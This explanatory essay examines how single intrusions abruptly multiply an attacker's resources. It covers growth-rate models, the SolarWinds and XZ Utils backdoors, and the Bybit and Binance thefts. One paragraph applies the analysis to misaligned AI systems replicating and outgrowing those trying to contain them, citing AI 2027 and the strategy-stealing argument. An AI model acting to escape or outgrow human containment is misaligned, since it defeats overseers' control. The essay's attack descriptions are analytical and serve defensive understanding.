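# Single High-Leverage Compromises: When One Intrusion Multiplies an Attacker's Resources

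## What is a resource jump, and why does a growth-rate model leave it out?

A resource jump is a large rise in what an attacker controls that comes from one compromise rather than steady growth. Suppose an attacker controls 100 computers, and the organisations trying to remove it control 100,000. The attacker breaks into a company whose software runs on half of the defenders' machines and slips its own code into the next update. By the next morning, it has a way into 50,000 more computers. The ratio of the attacker's computers to the defenders' has gone, at least nominally, from 1:1,000 to about 1:1.

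An attacker's money can also jump. In October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blames TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, according to ABC News' *US has seized $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency stolen from Binance* (2026).

Arguments about whether defenders can contain an attacker often compare how fast the attacker's resources grow with how fast defenders take them away. A resource jump is hard to express as either rate.

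### The growth-rate model

Write x for what the attacker holds, in machines or in dollars. The simplest growth-rate model of containment is

dx/dt = (g − c)x

Here g is the growth rate, the amount each unit the attacker holds brings in per year, and c is the removal rate, the share defenders take back per year. The attacker's small starting stock is called its foothold. Growth compounds because each period's gain is proportional to what the attacker already has. The foothold grows exponentially if g exceeds c, and shrinks towards nothing if c exceeds g, which means defenders have contained it.

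If the attacker with 100 machines doubles its holdings every six months, after removals, it needs ten doublings (2¹⁰ = 1,024), or five years, to match the defenders' 100,000. That pace means g − c is about 1.4 per year, for example a growth rate of 3.0 and a removal rate of 1.6. If the defenders raise the removal rate to 3.5 during those five years, g − c becomes negative and the foothold halves about every 17 months. The model is reassuring largely because it gives the defenders years to notice the trend and change c.

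The idea came into computer security from the study of disease. White, Kephart and Chess (1995), in *Computer Viruses*, described models that they and their colleagues had built at IBM, where an infected computer has some chance each day of infecting another and some chance of being found and cleaned. They called the two rates the birth rate and the death rate of the virus. Below an epidemic threshold, where deaths outpace births, a virus may reach a few machines but always dies out. Above it, a virus has a chance to spread, though it can still vanish early through bad luck. (In the standard mathematics of such processes, a virus on a single machine with a birth rate five times its death rate still has a one-in-five chance of extinction.)

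The full equation from that work, which Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues (2008), in *Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks*, set out, also includes a ceiling:

dη/dt = β⟨k⟩η(1 − η/N) − δη

Of the N machines, η are infected, and each machine has ⟨k⟩ links to others on average. The infection rate along a link is β, and the cure rate is δ. While the infection is small, the bracket is close to 1 and the equation reduces to the simple model, with g = β⟨k⟩ and c = δ. As fewer uninfected machines remain, the infection levels off. If g is five times c, it levels off at 80% of the network.

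IBM's records suggest that ordinary spread is slower than even this. White and colleagues had six years of incident reports from several hundred thousand PCs, in which viruses took months or years to become widespread. Their theory predicts that growth can be close to linear when people exchange software mostly within small circles. If steady growth is slower than exponential, an attacker needs even longer to gain the same resources without a jump.

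A similar contest between growth and removal appears in debates about whether a small group of misaligned AI systems, pursuing goals their developers did not intend, could outgrow a majority trying to contain it. In *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a work of fiction, self-copying AI systems multiply from about 100,000 to about a million within months while governments hunt them down. *The strategy-stealing assumption*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2019), examines a related premise that for any strategy an unaligned AI might use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has a matching one. Because this premise compares groups of similar size, an event that abruptly changes the size of one group matters to any argument built on it.

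### What the equation assumes about gains

The model treats gains as proportional, small and continuous. At a doubling every six months, an attacker with 100 machines gains about four-tenths of a machine per day and passes through every level between 100 and 100,000. This was a fair description of the viruses of the early 1990s, which moved from one PC to the next, often on a floppy disk. More infected PCs meant more infected disks in circulation.

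The intrusion at the software company does not fit the growth-rate model. The attacker's gain depended on how many customers the company had, and it would have been the same for an attacker with ten machines or ten thousand. The equation can reproduce this gain only if the net growth rate rises to about 1,600 times its usual value for one day and then drops back. A rate chosen this way describes what happened but is of no use for prediction.

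Chakrabarti and colleagues objected that the older model gives every machine roughly the same number of links, whereas real networks have a few hubs with very many. They proved that in their own model an infection dies out if β/δ is below a threshold of 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix, which is the table of which machines link to which. For a single hub linked to 10,000 machines that have no other links, the eigenvalue is 100, so the threshold is 1/100. The older model uses the average number of links, about 2, so its threshold is 1/2. An infection can therefore persist at a β/δ one-fiftieth as large as the older model requires. The Chakrabarti model comes closer to describing a resource jump, because it matters which machine the attacker holds as well as how many. But infection still travels link by link at a fixed rate, while a software update can go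 out to every customer at once.

The simple equation also leaves out any effect of size on containment. It keeps c the same at every size, so if defenders can contain 100 machines, they can contain ten million. People who worry about jumps usually have in mind a containment threshold, a resource level beyond which defenders can no longer reverse the attacker's position. This differs from the epidemic threshold, which is a condition on rates that applies at any size. A containment threshold exists only if removal gets harder as the attacker's holdings grow, for instance because the attacker has taken over the tools that defenders use to look for it. An attacker that grows steadily spends years below this threshold, where anyone watching can see it, while one that jumps may spend almost no time there.

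### Reach, use, retention and conversion

The 50,000 figure in the opening example is the jump's reach, which is the number of systems, or the value, that a compromise makes accessible in principle. Reach is often the first number published, and it is usually the largest.

The attacker may use very little of this reach, because working through a victim's network takes skilled labour and every extra victim is another chance of discovery. The retained gain is the part of the reach that the attacker uses and still holds after defenders respond. If the attacker enters 200 of the 50,000 machines, and defenders find and clean 150, the retained gain is 50 machines. An attacker that began with 100 machines now has 150, still far from parity.

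An attacker may also retain a gain in a form it cannot use directly. It cannot pay for servers with stolen documents, and stolen cryptocurrency buys little until someone exchanges it. A gain compounds only to the extent that the attacker can turn it into something it needs, such as money, computing power or further access.

The Binance theft illustrates the last two steps. By 12 November 2026, the US government and private companies had frozen more than $2.7 billion of the $6.3 billion stolen, or about 43%. *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reported that a Justice Department official rounded this up to "about half". The retained gain at that date was therefore at most about $3.6 billion. Ten days later, Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) put the frozen sum at $2.85 billion and reported that another $2.35 billion was still in wallets linked to the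 attack. The thieves held this money but had apparently not yet cashed it out.

Converting the stolen funds also costs money. The thieves spent days swapping their haul for coins that they could exchange for ordinary currency, according to Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*. Michael Barnhart, who tracks North Korean hackers at the security company DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor usually passes stolen funds straight to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. The group's usable income is therefore its retained gain minus the launderers' share, which outsiders do not know.

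### The gain ratio

The gain ratio allows a theft of money to be compared with an intrusion into a software company by how far each moved the attacker from its starting point. It is the retained gain divided by what the attacker spent or held beforehand. The example with 50 extra machines has a ratio of 0.5, which is good growth for a month, whereas a ratio of 500 is clearly a jump.

Both parts of the fraction are hard to measure. The numerator keeps changing for months as defenders freeze funds and clean machines, and for espionage it may have no price at all. The records also underrepresent small cases. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, studied 956 thefts and leaks of personal records between 2000 and 2008, and found far fewer small cases than the pattern among the large ones implied. They argued that small cases were missing from the data, since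 millions of hacked home computers should have produced a huge number of them. If a catalogue misses small gains, the typical gain will look bigger than it is.

The ratio's denominator is harder to estimate, because attackers do not publish budgets and because measuring what they spent can give a very different answer from measuring what they held. If, for illustration, the Binance operation cost $10 million, a retained gain of $3.6 billion gives a ratio of 360. But Greig describes TraderTraitor as having stolen billions of dollars over the past decade. If the group or its sponsors still had $2 billion of that, the ratio measured against holdings is 1.8. A group that succeeds once in a hundred attempts has also paid for the ninety-nine failures, which rarely become public.

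### Supply-chain attacks and backdoors

Some intrusions have unusually wide reach. In a supply-chain attack, the intruder gets to its victims through software or a service that they already trust. CISA (2021), the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes how an attacker can enter a software vendor's network and add malicious code to a product before the vendor sends it to customers. The customers then install it themselves, like any other release, so the attacker can reach many of them by breaking into one vendor. The agency's example is the attack on Orion, a product of the US company SolarWinds.

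A backdoor is an undocumented way of gaining access to a computer system, according to the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency. Backdoors and supply-chain attacks often go together, since a backdoor is a natural thing to hide in someone else's product. An attacker did this with XZ Utils, a compression tool widely used on Linux systems. Either can also occur alone. A programmer can leave a backdoor in a single company's server, and a poisoned update can steal passwords and leave nothing behind.

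### Heavy tails

Averaging jumps into g could repair the growth-rate model if jumps came in a typical size, but that depends on how their sizes vary.

A distribution has a heavy tail when very large events are rare but common enough to dominate the total. In the most familiar case the chance that a gain X exceeds some size x falls as a power of x:

P(X > x) ∝ x^(−b)

The number b is the tail exponent, and the smaller it is, the more the largest events dominate. Imagine 1,000 thefts, each worth at least $1 million. About 200 of them would be worth at least $10 million if b = 0.7, compared with about 10 if b = 2.

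| Thefts larger than | Expected number, b = 0.7 | Expected number, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 200 | 10 |
| $100 million | 40 | 0.1 |
| $1 billion | 8 | 0.001 |

With b = 2, the thefts add up to about $2 billion, and the largest is probably worth a few tens of millions, a small part of the total. With b = 0.7, the total averages only about 3.3 times the largest single theft, however many thefts there are.

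Maillart and Sornette estimated b = 0.7 ± 0.1 from data on the number of personal records lost per event, using events above about 70,000 records. The largest was the breach of the retailer TJX, which probably exposed more than 90 million. When b is below 1, the mathematical average is infinite, so the average in any real catalogue keeps drifting upwards as the catalogue gets longer, because a bigger event eventually arrives. Maillart and Sornette calculated that cumulative losses grow roughly as time to the power 1.4, even when the number of events per year stays flat.

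They also inferred that once an intruder is inside an organisation, taking many records is not much harder than taking a few. If that is right, the size of the gain depends mostly on which organisation the attacker happened to breach.

The data stop in 2008, and they count exposed records, which are closer to a measure of reach than of retained gain. The tail also has a limit, since no thief can take more than a victim has, and the same study found that the largest losses rise with the size of the organisation. But over the range where the pattern holds, averaging jumps into g does not work, because an average taken from quiet years will be too low and one large event can raise it sharply.

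Heavy tails have a further consequence, the single big jump principle. Burioni and Vezzani (2019), in *Rare events in stochastic processes with sub-exponential distributions*, state that in heavy-tailed processes a rare, very large total comes from one large event rather than many small ones. Mathematicians have proved this for sums of independent gains drawn from the same distribution. If an attacker's gains are heavy-tailed and the attacker ends up far above the level steady growth would predict, they most likely got there through one compromise. A growth rate measured in the months before that compromise would have given defenders little warning.

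## What did SolarWinds give its attackers, and what did the XZ Utils backdoor nearly give?

The SolarWinds and XZ Utils intrusions both had very wide reach. In the spring of 2020 Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, put a backdoor into SolarWinds software updates that up to 18,000 organisations downloaded. It then broke into about a hundred of them, or perhaps 1%. In early 2024 somebody using the name Jia Tan hid a backdoor in XZ Utils. It was discovered within five weeks, before most of the Linux systems that could have run it had installed it, and there is no public evidence that Jia Tan used it to break into any of them.

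### The SolarWinds intrusion

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells software for managing computer networks. Its Orion product lets an IT department monitor every server, firewall and printer from one screen. To do this, Orion connects to almost everything on a customer's network, so an intruder who controls it starts from an unusually good position.

Nobody has established how the SVR first got into SolarWinds. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by the US Congress's audit office, dates the start of the breach to as early as January 2019. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* (May 2021) lists three likely routes: an unknown flaw in another firm's product, guessed passwords, or deception of an employee. The intruders then spent at least nine months in SolarWinds' email and software development systems, studying how the company worked. They also gathered files that SolarWinds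 believes contained source code.

In autumn 2019 the intruders tested whether they could alter Orion unnoticed and have SolarWinds deliver the altered version to its customers. Their test code only checked whether a computer had a 32-bit or a 64-bit processor. NPR's *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack* reports that Adam Meyers, who led the investigation at the security company CrowdStrike, traced the code to 12 September. The test succeeded, and the intruders left Orion alone for the next five months.

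The attackers returned in February 2020 with a working backdoor, which the security company FireEye later named SUNBURST. Programmers write software as readable source code, and an automated build system translates it into a program that computers can run. The company then adds a digital signature, which any later change to the program invalidates. The attackers' tool waited for a build to start and swapped in a malicious file while the build was running. The stored source code, which SolarWinds' programmers might have reviewed, was unchanged. SolarWinds itself then signed the tampered program, so its signature was valid. SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* dates the first releases with the backdoor to 20 February. Customers downloaded the tainted updates between March and June.

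The backdoor lay dormant on a customer's server for up to two weeks, then sent out a short message containing the encoded name of the victim's network. Depending on the reply, it either shut itself down permanently or opened a channel for further commands, according to FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020). These messages gave the attackers a list of victims to choose from. Microsoft's *Deep dive into the Solorigate second-stage activation* (2021) estimates that they spent about a month choosing victims and preparing, then began working by hand inside the chosen networks around May. In June they removed their code from SolarWinds' build system.

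Several people saw traces of the intrusion during 2020 but did not recognise it. In July, Steven Adair, founder of the security company Volexity, found suspicious activity on a client's computers and suspected a bad SolarWinds update. He cleaned up the client's network but told neither SolarWinds nor the government, because he thought he had too little evidence. In the autumn, another security company, Palo Alto Networks, found a backdoor that seemed to come from Orion. It investigated with SolarWinds, but they closed the case without finding the cause. The US Justice Department, the security company Mandiant and Microsoft had also come across the intrusion about six months before it became public, according to Cybersecurity Help's summary of a *Wired* report.

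FireEye, itself one of the victims, discovered the compromise. A member of its security team noticed that an employee seemed to have two phones registered on his account and called him, and he said he had registered only one. Over the next few weeks, FireEye found that an intruder had stolen the tools it uses to test its clients' defences, and it traced the break-in to Orion. It called SolarWinds on 12 December 2020, and the news became public the next day.

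For about fourteen months, the SVR had access to only one company by this route. Over the next three months, it gained a possible way into thousands more. A defender who had known about the foothold in SolarWinds and tracked it up to February 2020 would have seen almost no growth.

### From 33,000 customers to about 100

Published estimates of the intrusion's size fell steeply as investigators moved from counting possible victims to counting actual ones. In its *Form 8-K* (2020), a notice to investors dated 14 December, SolarWinds wrote that it had alerted about 33,000 Orion customers and believed that fewer than 18,000 of them might have installed a tainted version. Many news reports mistook the 18,000 for the number of organisations hacked, and SolarWinds complained about this five months later.

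Estimates of how many networks the attackers had entered varied widely before the US government gave an official figure. In December 2020 Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, said about 50 were "genuinely impacted", according to CRN's *Kevin Mandia*. In January Schneier (2021), in *Latest on the SVR’s SolarWinds Hack*, relayed a figure of as many as 250, which had emerged as Amazon and Microsoft searched their cloud services for evidence. In February Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser for cyber matters, gave the official count of nine federal agencies and about 100 companies at the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki and Deputy National Security Advisor* (2021).

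| Date | Source | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | SolarWinds | Orion customers it alerted | About 33,000 |
| December 2020 | SolarWinds | Customers that may have installed a tainted version | Fewer than 18,000 |
| December 2020 | CRN, quoting Mandia | Organisations "genuinely impacted" | About 50 |
| January 2021 | Schneier | Networks entered | Up to 250 |
| February 2021 | White House | Agencies and companies compromised | 9 and about 100 |
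| May 2021 | SolarWinds | Customers hacked through SUNBURST | Fewer than 100 |

SolarWinds based its final figure on a sample of DNS records, which show when a computer looks up an internet address. Only a very small share of the affected servers had any contact with the attackers' command server. The company had an obvious interest in a low number, but its figure is close to the government's. The two figures may also measure slightly different things. CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies, Critical Infrastructure, and Private Sector* describes incidents that looked like the work of the same attackers at organisations where the agency had found no compromised copy of Orion, and the government's total may include some of these.

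The estimates imply that the attackers entered between about 0.3% and 1.4% of the 18,000 organisations. The government's count works out at one in 165.

The victims included the Treasury, the Justice and Energy departments, the Pentagon, Microsoft, Intel and Cisco. Neuberger said the attackers had probably obtained any file or email on a compromised network. A foreign intelligence service would probably value access to the US Treasury more than access to several thousand ordinary firms, so the number of victims is a poor measure of how much the SVR learned.

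### Why the SVR used so little of its reach

The attackers could never have reached some of the 18,000 customers. SolarWinds explained in 2021 that the figure came from its download records, and that some customers had never installed the update or had installed it on a server with no internet access, where the backdoor could not contact anyone. The company did not say how many customers this ruled out. But the White House said in April 2021 that the SVR had the ability to spy on or disrupt more than 16,000 computer systems, as quoted in The Record's *White House formally blames Russian intelligence service SVR for SolarWinds hack*. The attackers' choices therefore probably explain most of the gap between 18,000 and 100.

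One reason was the labour each victim required. After picking a victim, the attackers installed a second tool, which Microsoft found they had prepared separately for every machine. File names, folders, internet addresses and even the passwords on their archives differed, so a defender who found one copy learned little that would help find the others. Microsoft's analysts called this "an incredible effort normally not seen with other adversaries". Outsiders have only rough estimates of how many people the SVR assigned to the operation. But preparing even a few hundred machines this way is a big job, and doing it for 18,000 networks would have needed a very large organisation.

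A second reason was the risk of exposure. Every backdoor depended on keeping secret that Orion's updates were tainted, so a mistake at one victim could expose them all. The attackers seem to have known this, because they launched the second tool indirectly, which made it look unconnected to Orion. If a defender found the tool, the backdoor that had delivered it might still survive.

A little arithmetic shows how strongly a shared secret limits use. Suppose that every victim is worth the same, and that each one the attackers enter carries a 1% chance of exposing the whole operation before it has yielded anything. If they enter n victims, the operation survives with probability 0.99ⁿ, so the expected yield is

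n × 0.99ⁿ

The expected yield is highest at about n = 100, where the operation survives 37% of the time and the expected yield is 37 victims. With 500 victims, it survives less than 1% of the time and the expected yield falls to about three. The best number depends only on the risk per victim, so it is about 100 whether the attackers could have entered 1,000 organisations or 18,000. Extra reach still gives them a better choice of victims, but entering more than about 100 lowers the expected yield.

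The 1% is invented, so its agreement with the real number of victims is not evidence for the formula. Real spies also copy material as they go and keep it after discovery, which makes additional victims more attractive than the formula implies. But the SVR did face the danger the formula describes. It chose to enter FireEye, a company whose business is finding intruders, and FireEye's investigation ended the whole operation.

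The attackers' aims also mattered, because a spy agency wants particular secrets and most of Orion's customers had none that it needed. Microsoft's analysts suggested that the attackers removed their code from the build system in June because they had reached enough interesting targets. Later updates were clean, so customers that installed them lost the backdoor, although anything the attackers had already added to their networks could remain. The SVR therefore let its reach shrink for six months before anyone caught it, which suggests that it did not lack reach.

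An attacker with different aims might have used far more of this access. Someone who wants to wreck computers needs secrecy only until the attack begins, and can send the same destructive command to every victim without preparing each one by hand. In 2021, a US official told reporters that an attacker can move from spying to disrupting a network "at the blink of an eye", faster than defenders can respond. The Russian military had used a tainted software update this way in the 2017 NotPetya attack. The figure of about 1% therefore describes careful espionage and shouldn't be treated as a general limit on how much of their access attackers can use.

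### What the SVR lost and what it kept

Within days of their discovery, thousands of backdoors that had been waiting for instructions since the spring became nearly useless to the attackers. On 13 December, FireEye published the means to detect SUNBURST, and CISA issued an emergency directive to federal agencies. Krebs on Security (2020) reported that by 15 December Microsoft had taken over a key internet domain that the intruders used to control infected systems.

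Defenders needed much longer to remove the attackers from the hundred or so networks they had entered. FireEye had found that the attackers preferred to log in with real employees' credentials and deleted their backdoors once they could log in that way, so removing SUNBURST from such a network did not lock them out. In February 2021 Neuberger said that the attackers had concentrated on the systems that manage users' identities, which are the hardest part of a network to clean, and that the investigation would take several more months.

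Defenders could not take back what the SVR had already copied, including months of email and FireEye's testing tools. The SVR had also viewed small portions of the source code for Azure, Intune and Exchange, according to Microsoft's own account in a timeline kept by ChannelE2E. It had turned a foothold in one company into access to about 100 organisations, a large increase. Counting every organisation the compromised update reached would have given 18,000, too high by a factor of about 165. The increase also looks smaller relative to everything else that a national intelligence service already controlled.

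Whether the gain compounded is harder to judge. A stolen testing tool or another company's source code might help an attacker break into the next network. Neuberger pointed out that many of the private victims were technology companies, some with products that could be used to launch further intrusions. If the SVR had done to one of them what it did to SolarWinds, the first large gain in access would have led to a second. There is no public evidence that it did so on anything like the same scale.

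### How a compression library came to guard remote logins

Lasse Collin designed the XZ file format with help from others between 2005 and 2008, and in 2021 he was still maintaining XZ Utils as an unpaid hobby. The core of the project is liblzma, a library of code that other programs load to compress or decompress data.

Administrators usually control Linux servers remotely through OpenSSH, whose server component, sshd, listens for connections and decides who may log in. The original sshd does not use the compression library liblzma. But the makers of Debian, Fedora and several other distributions (packaged versions of Linux) had modified sshd to report to systemd, the program that starts and supervises other programs. The modified sshd loaded systemd's library, which in turn loaded liblzma. On these systems, a change to a compression tool could therefore alter how a server handled logins.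 Andres Freund, a software developer, described this connection in the message that made the backdoor public, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024).

The backdoor checked for hidden commands at the start of an incoming connection. Someone who knew how to send them could run any program on the server without logging in. Everyone else could still log in, but it took a little longer.

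### Jia Tan's two and a half years

In *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), the programmer Russ Cox pieced together how the attacker gained control of the project. Jia Tan sent a first small contribution on 29 October 2021. It and the ones that followed were harmless and slightly useful, and Collin had accepted several by spring 2022.

Then other people began to complain. In April 2022 someone called Jigar Kumar wrote to the project's mailing list that contributions waited there for years. In May someone called Dennis Ens asked whether anyone was still maintaining part of the project. Over the next two months both grew ruder and pressed Collin to hand over to a new maintainer. Collin answered that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and reminded them that this was "an unpaid hobby project". He added that Jia Tan might soon have a bigger role. Cox thinks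 both complainers were probably fakes, created to push Collin into giving Jia Tan that role. Many of the email addresses involved have turned up nowhere else on the internet.

By the end of June 2022, Collin was calling Jia Tan practically a co-maintainer. By 30 December 2022, Jia Tan could change the project's code directly, and on 18 March 2023 Jia Tan published a release for the first time. In June 2023, another stranger, Hans Jansen, contributed a change that made the program choose its fastest method at start-up. The change looked like an ordinary improvement, but the backdoor later depended on it. In January 2024, Jia Tan moved the project's website to a service that Jia Tan controlled.

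The attack itself began on 23 February 2024, when Jia Tan hid the malicious code in files that looked like samples for testing the compressor. Such files are meant to be unreadable, so nobody was likely to review them. Version 5.6.0 came out the next day. Its download package contained a script, absent from the public source code, that put the backdoor into the finished program. Jia Tan then lobbied for adoption of the new version, starting with the people preparing Fedora 40. Version 5.6.1, with an updated backdoor, followed on 9 March. Later that month Hans Jansen reappeared and asked Debian to adopt it, with support from more email addresses that had no history.

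Over several weeks, Freund had noticed that remote logins on a test version of Debian were using too much processing power. A failed login that used to take 0.3 seconds now took 0.8. He had also seen errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. He traced both problems to liblzma and at first assumed someone had tampered with Debian's copy. On 28 March he realised that the official release was compromised and privately warned Debian and the other distributions. Debian went back to an older version that day, and Freund told the public on 29 March.

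The XZ Utils attacker had worked for 29 months and had a working backdoor in a public release for 33 days. Neither Cox nor Freund reports that anyone used it to break into a computer. On the public evidence, the retained gain and the gain ratio were both zero.

### How near was the near miss?

The backdoor could threaten a computer's remote logins only if the distribution included one of the two bad versions and its sshd loaded liblzma. Far fewer systems met both conditions than met either one.

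| System | Had taken in a bad version by 28 March 2024 | sshd loaded liblzma |
|---|---|---|
| Debian unstable and testing | Yes | Yes |
| Fedora Rawhide and Fedora 40 beta | Yes | Yes |
| Arch, Gentoo | Yes | No |
| Ubuntu | Request from Jia Tan pending | Yes |
| Debian stable | No | Yes |

Developers and enthusiasts use Debian's unstable and testing branches, and Fedora's Rawhide and beta, to try out software before it goes into a finished release. Hardly anyone would run a bank or a hospital on them. Linux Compatible also lists a notice from Kali Linux and describes most of the affected distributions as very new or constantly updated. The backdoor also worked only on 64-bit Linux with the most common type of processor, and only in packages built in the Debian or Red Hat style. Claims that the attacker nearly controlled the whole internet, or half of all servers, go well beyond this evidence.

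But the backdoor could have reached systems that people use for real work if it had gone unnoticed for a few more weeks. Fedora 40 left beta in late April 2024, less than four weeks after Freund's message, and Jia Tan had asked Ubuntu to take version 5.6.1 on the day Freund raised the alarm.

Even then, the attacker's reach would have grown gradually, because many organisations wait months or years before they move their servers to a new release. It might eventually have passed the 18,000 reached through SolarWinds by a wide margin, but no source gives a sound estimate of by how much. On 20 March 2024 Collin also proposed listing Jia Tan as a joint maintainer of the compression code in the Linux kernel, the core of every Linux system. Cox sees no bad intent on Collin's part, but the position would have given the attacker leverage over even more widely used software.

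### Was it luck?

Many people concluded that only luck had prevented a vast jump in the attacker's resources. Freund was not looking for a backdoor, and his message said he was neither a security researcher nor a reverse engineer. The decisive clue was a half-second delay, which most people would blame on a busy computer. Others had already seen signs of the backdoor without recognizing them. On 4 March, Red Hat's distributions began to show Valgrind errors at the point where the backdoor's code took over. Jia Tan published a false explanation on 8 March and a real fix, disguised as new test files, the next day. Cox calls the false explanation an effective misdirection, and it worked for nearly three weeks.

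Wide use may instead make discovery likely, because a backdoor in popular software has to escape the notice of a huge number of people. Much of the record supports this. Gentoo users reported crashes on the day version 5.6.0 came out, although those seem to have come from a genuine bug in the change Hans Jansen had supplied. The Valgrind errors appeared nine days after the release, and Freund had found the backdoor after 33 days. Early users of unreleased software are also unusually good at finding faults, because many are programmers who run diagnostic tools and expect problems. It was a coincidence that Freund was the one who found it, but distributions keep test versions for months so that somebody will find such problems.

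Routine maintenance was also about to interfere with the attack. On 29 February, a developer proposed that systemd's library stop loading liblzma, as part of a general effort to make the library smaller, and the project accepted the change on 5 March. The change would apparently have defeated the attack on any distribution that adopted it, even if nobody had discovered the backdoor. Cox mentions security researcher Kevin Beaumont's speculation that the attacker saw the change coming and rushed. If so, other people's routine work partly caused the sloppiness that exposed the backdoor. However, the change would not have protected a release that combined the older systemd with the newer XZ, which was a real possibility that spring.

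It helps to separate the chance of discovery from its timing. Suppose that N people use the affected software, and that on any given day each has a probability q of noticing something odd and following it to its cause. The chance that the backdoor is still secret after t days is

(1 − q)^(Nt) ≈ e^(−qNt)

If q is one in ten million, the chance of discovery within 33 days is about 28% with 100,000 users. With ten million users, the average wait for discovery is one day. Wide use does make discovery likely and quick, but in the second case ten million machines are already running the backdoor when that wait begins, and the attacker has about a day to use them. That is far too short for the SVR's method, which took weeks of preparation for each victim, but it may be enough for an attacker who only wants to send one automated command to every machine at once.

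These numbers are invented, and q can vary. Skilled testers raise it, while an attacker can lower it, as Jia Tan did by removing the Valgrind errors. A better programmer might also have avoided the slow logins. The formula also treats each user's chance of detecting the backdoor as independent, but a convincing false explanation can satisfy everyone at once.

SolarWinds is the best evidence against relying on a large number of users to notice a backdoor. Up to 18,000 organisations downloaded its tainted updates, including some of the most security-conscious in the world, yet almost nine months passed between the first deliveries and FireEye's call to alert the company. Orion's customers could not inspect its source code, whereas Freund could inspect XZ's. More importantly, SUNBURST did almost nothing on most of the machines it reached, so most users had nothing to notice. The XZ backdoor,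 by contrast, ran whenever sshd started on any affected system, whether or not that system interested the attacker.

The luck in the XZ case was therefore mainly in the timing. The backdoor's faults were so visible that somebody would probably have found it within months, and Freund happened to find it before the finished releases came out. A quieter backdoor might have gone undetected for as long as SUNBURST did, or longer. Nobody knows how often that happens, because undiscovered backdoors can't be counted. Cox describes the XZ attack as apparently the first serious *known* supply-chain attack on widely used open-source software.

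## How did single intrusions at Bybit and Binance yield billions of dollars?

In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai. In October 2026 thieves took about $6.34 billion from Binance. The FBI blames the same North Korean group, TraderTraitor, for both thefts, although North Korea denies the Binance theft. The exchange thieves took money directly, most of it within minutes, whereas the SVR had to work through its SolarWinds victims one at a time and gained mostly information.

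Defenders froze about 45% of the funds stolen from Binance but only about 4% of those stolen from Bybit, mainly because the thieves took different kinds of coin in the two attacks.

### How an exchange holds its customers' money

A cryptocurrency runs on a blockchain, a public record of transfers that many computers share. Coins belong to an address, and each address has a private key, a long secret number. The owner uses the key to make a digital signature for each transfer of coins. The network's computers check that the signature fits the address, but not who made it or why, and they have no routine way to undo a transfer. A wallet is the software or device that stores the keys and makes the signatures.

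An exchange holds the keys to most of its customers' coins. It pools the coins in its own wallets and records in a database how much it owes each person. A few wallets can therefore hold the savings of millions of people.

Exchanges use two main kinds of wallet. A hot wallet is connected to the internet, and software signs its transfers automatically, so customers can withdraw coins within minutes at any hour. An offline wallet, also called a cold wallet, keeps its keys on devices with no internet connection, and several people usually have to approve each transfer. An exchange normally keeps a working balance in its hot wallets and tops them up from the offline ones.

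A valid signature from an ordinary wallet can send the whole balance as easily as one dollar. Exchanges set limits, such as a daily maximum or an extra approval for large sums, but they usually enforce them in their own software, which checks each withdrawal before passing it on for signature. An intruder who reaches the signing step by another route bypasses these checks and can take everything in the wallet.

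Bank thieves face more obstacles because other institutions have to carry out their orders. In 2016, hackers whom US prosecutors also link to North Korea sent orders to move about $951 million out of the Bangladesh central bank's account in New York. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York blocked most of them, and the thieves got away with $81 million.

### Bybit staff approve a transfer they cannot see

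Bybit kept much of its ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, in an offline wallet. The wallet was a small program on the blockchain, written to release coins only after several authorized employees had signed. To prepare a transfer, the staff used a website run by another company, Safe.

According to Safe, the attackers broke into a Safe developer's laptop on 4 February 2025 and used the developer's access to reach where the company stored its website. On 19 February they changed the site's code. The new code activated only for Bybit's wallet and did not affect Safe's other customers.

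Two days later, Bybit's staff set up a routine transfer from the offline wallet to one they used for daily business. Their screens showed the expected amount and destination, but the altered page sent their signing devices a different instruction, which was to replace the program that controlled the wallet with one the attackers had written. Because the devices were separate hardware, the staff could have caught the switch there, but the devices showed the instruction as technical code that very few people can read. Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, signed last and noticed nothing wrong.

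Every signature was genuine, and the keys never left their devices. The staff thought they were moving part of the balance, but their signatures gave the attackers control of all of it. The attackers took about 400,000 ether and some tokens that represent ether, then restored Safe's original code within minutes.

Keeping keys offline protects them from theft, but it doesn't protect people who cannot tell what they are signing. Requiring several signatures didn't help much either, because that guards against one dishonest or careless employee, and here all the signers were looking at the same false page.

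### Where the Bybit money went

Ether is hard to freeze, and the thieves moved quickly. Zhou reported on 4 March, eleven days after the theft, that they had already turned 83% of the stolen ether into bitcoin. On 21 April he published a fuller breakdown, using a total of $1.4 billion. (Published totals range from $1.4 billion to $1.5 billion, probably because the price of ether was moving.)

| Status on 21 April 2025 | Share | Approximate value |
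|---|---|---|
| Still traceable | 68.6% | $960 million |
| Trail lost | 27.6% | $390 million |
| Frozen | 3.8% | $54 million |

Anyone can follow stolen coins from one address to the next on a public blockchain, but the thieves still control them. Investigators get a chance to stop the coins when they reach a company that can freeze them, such as an exchange. One company had issued tokens that represented ether deposited with it, and it made holders wait several hours to withdraw. That delay gave it time to take back about $43 million worth of stolen tokens before the thieves could cash them in.

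Bybit borrowed and bought enough ether to cover its customers' losses within days. This rescued the customers and cost the thieves nothing.

### Binance: five months of preparation

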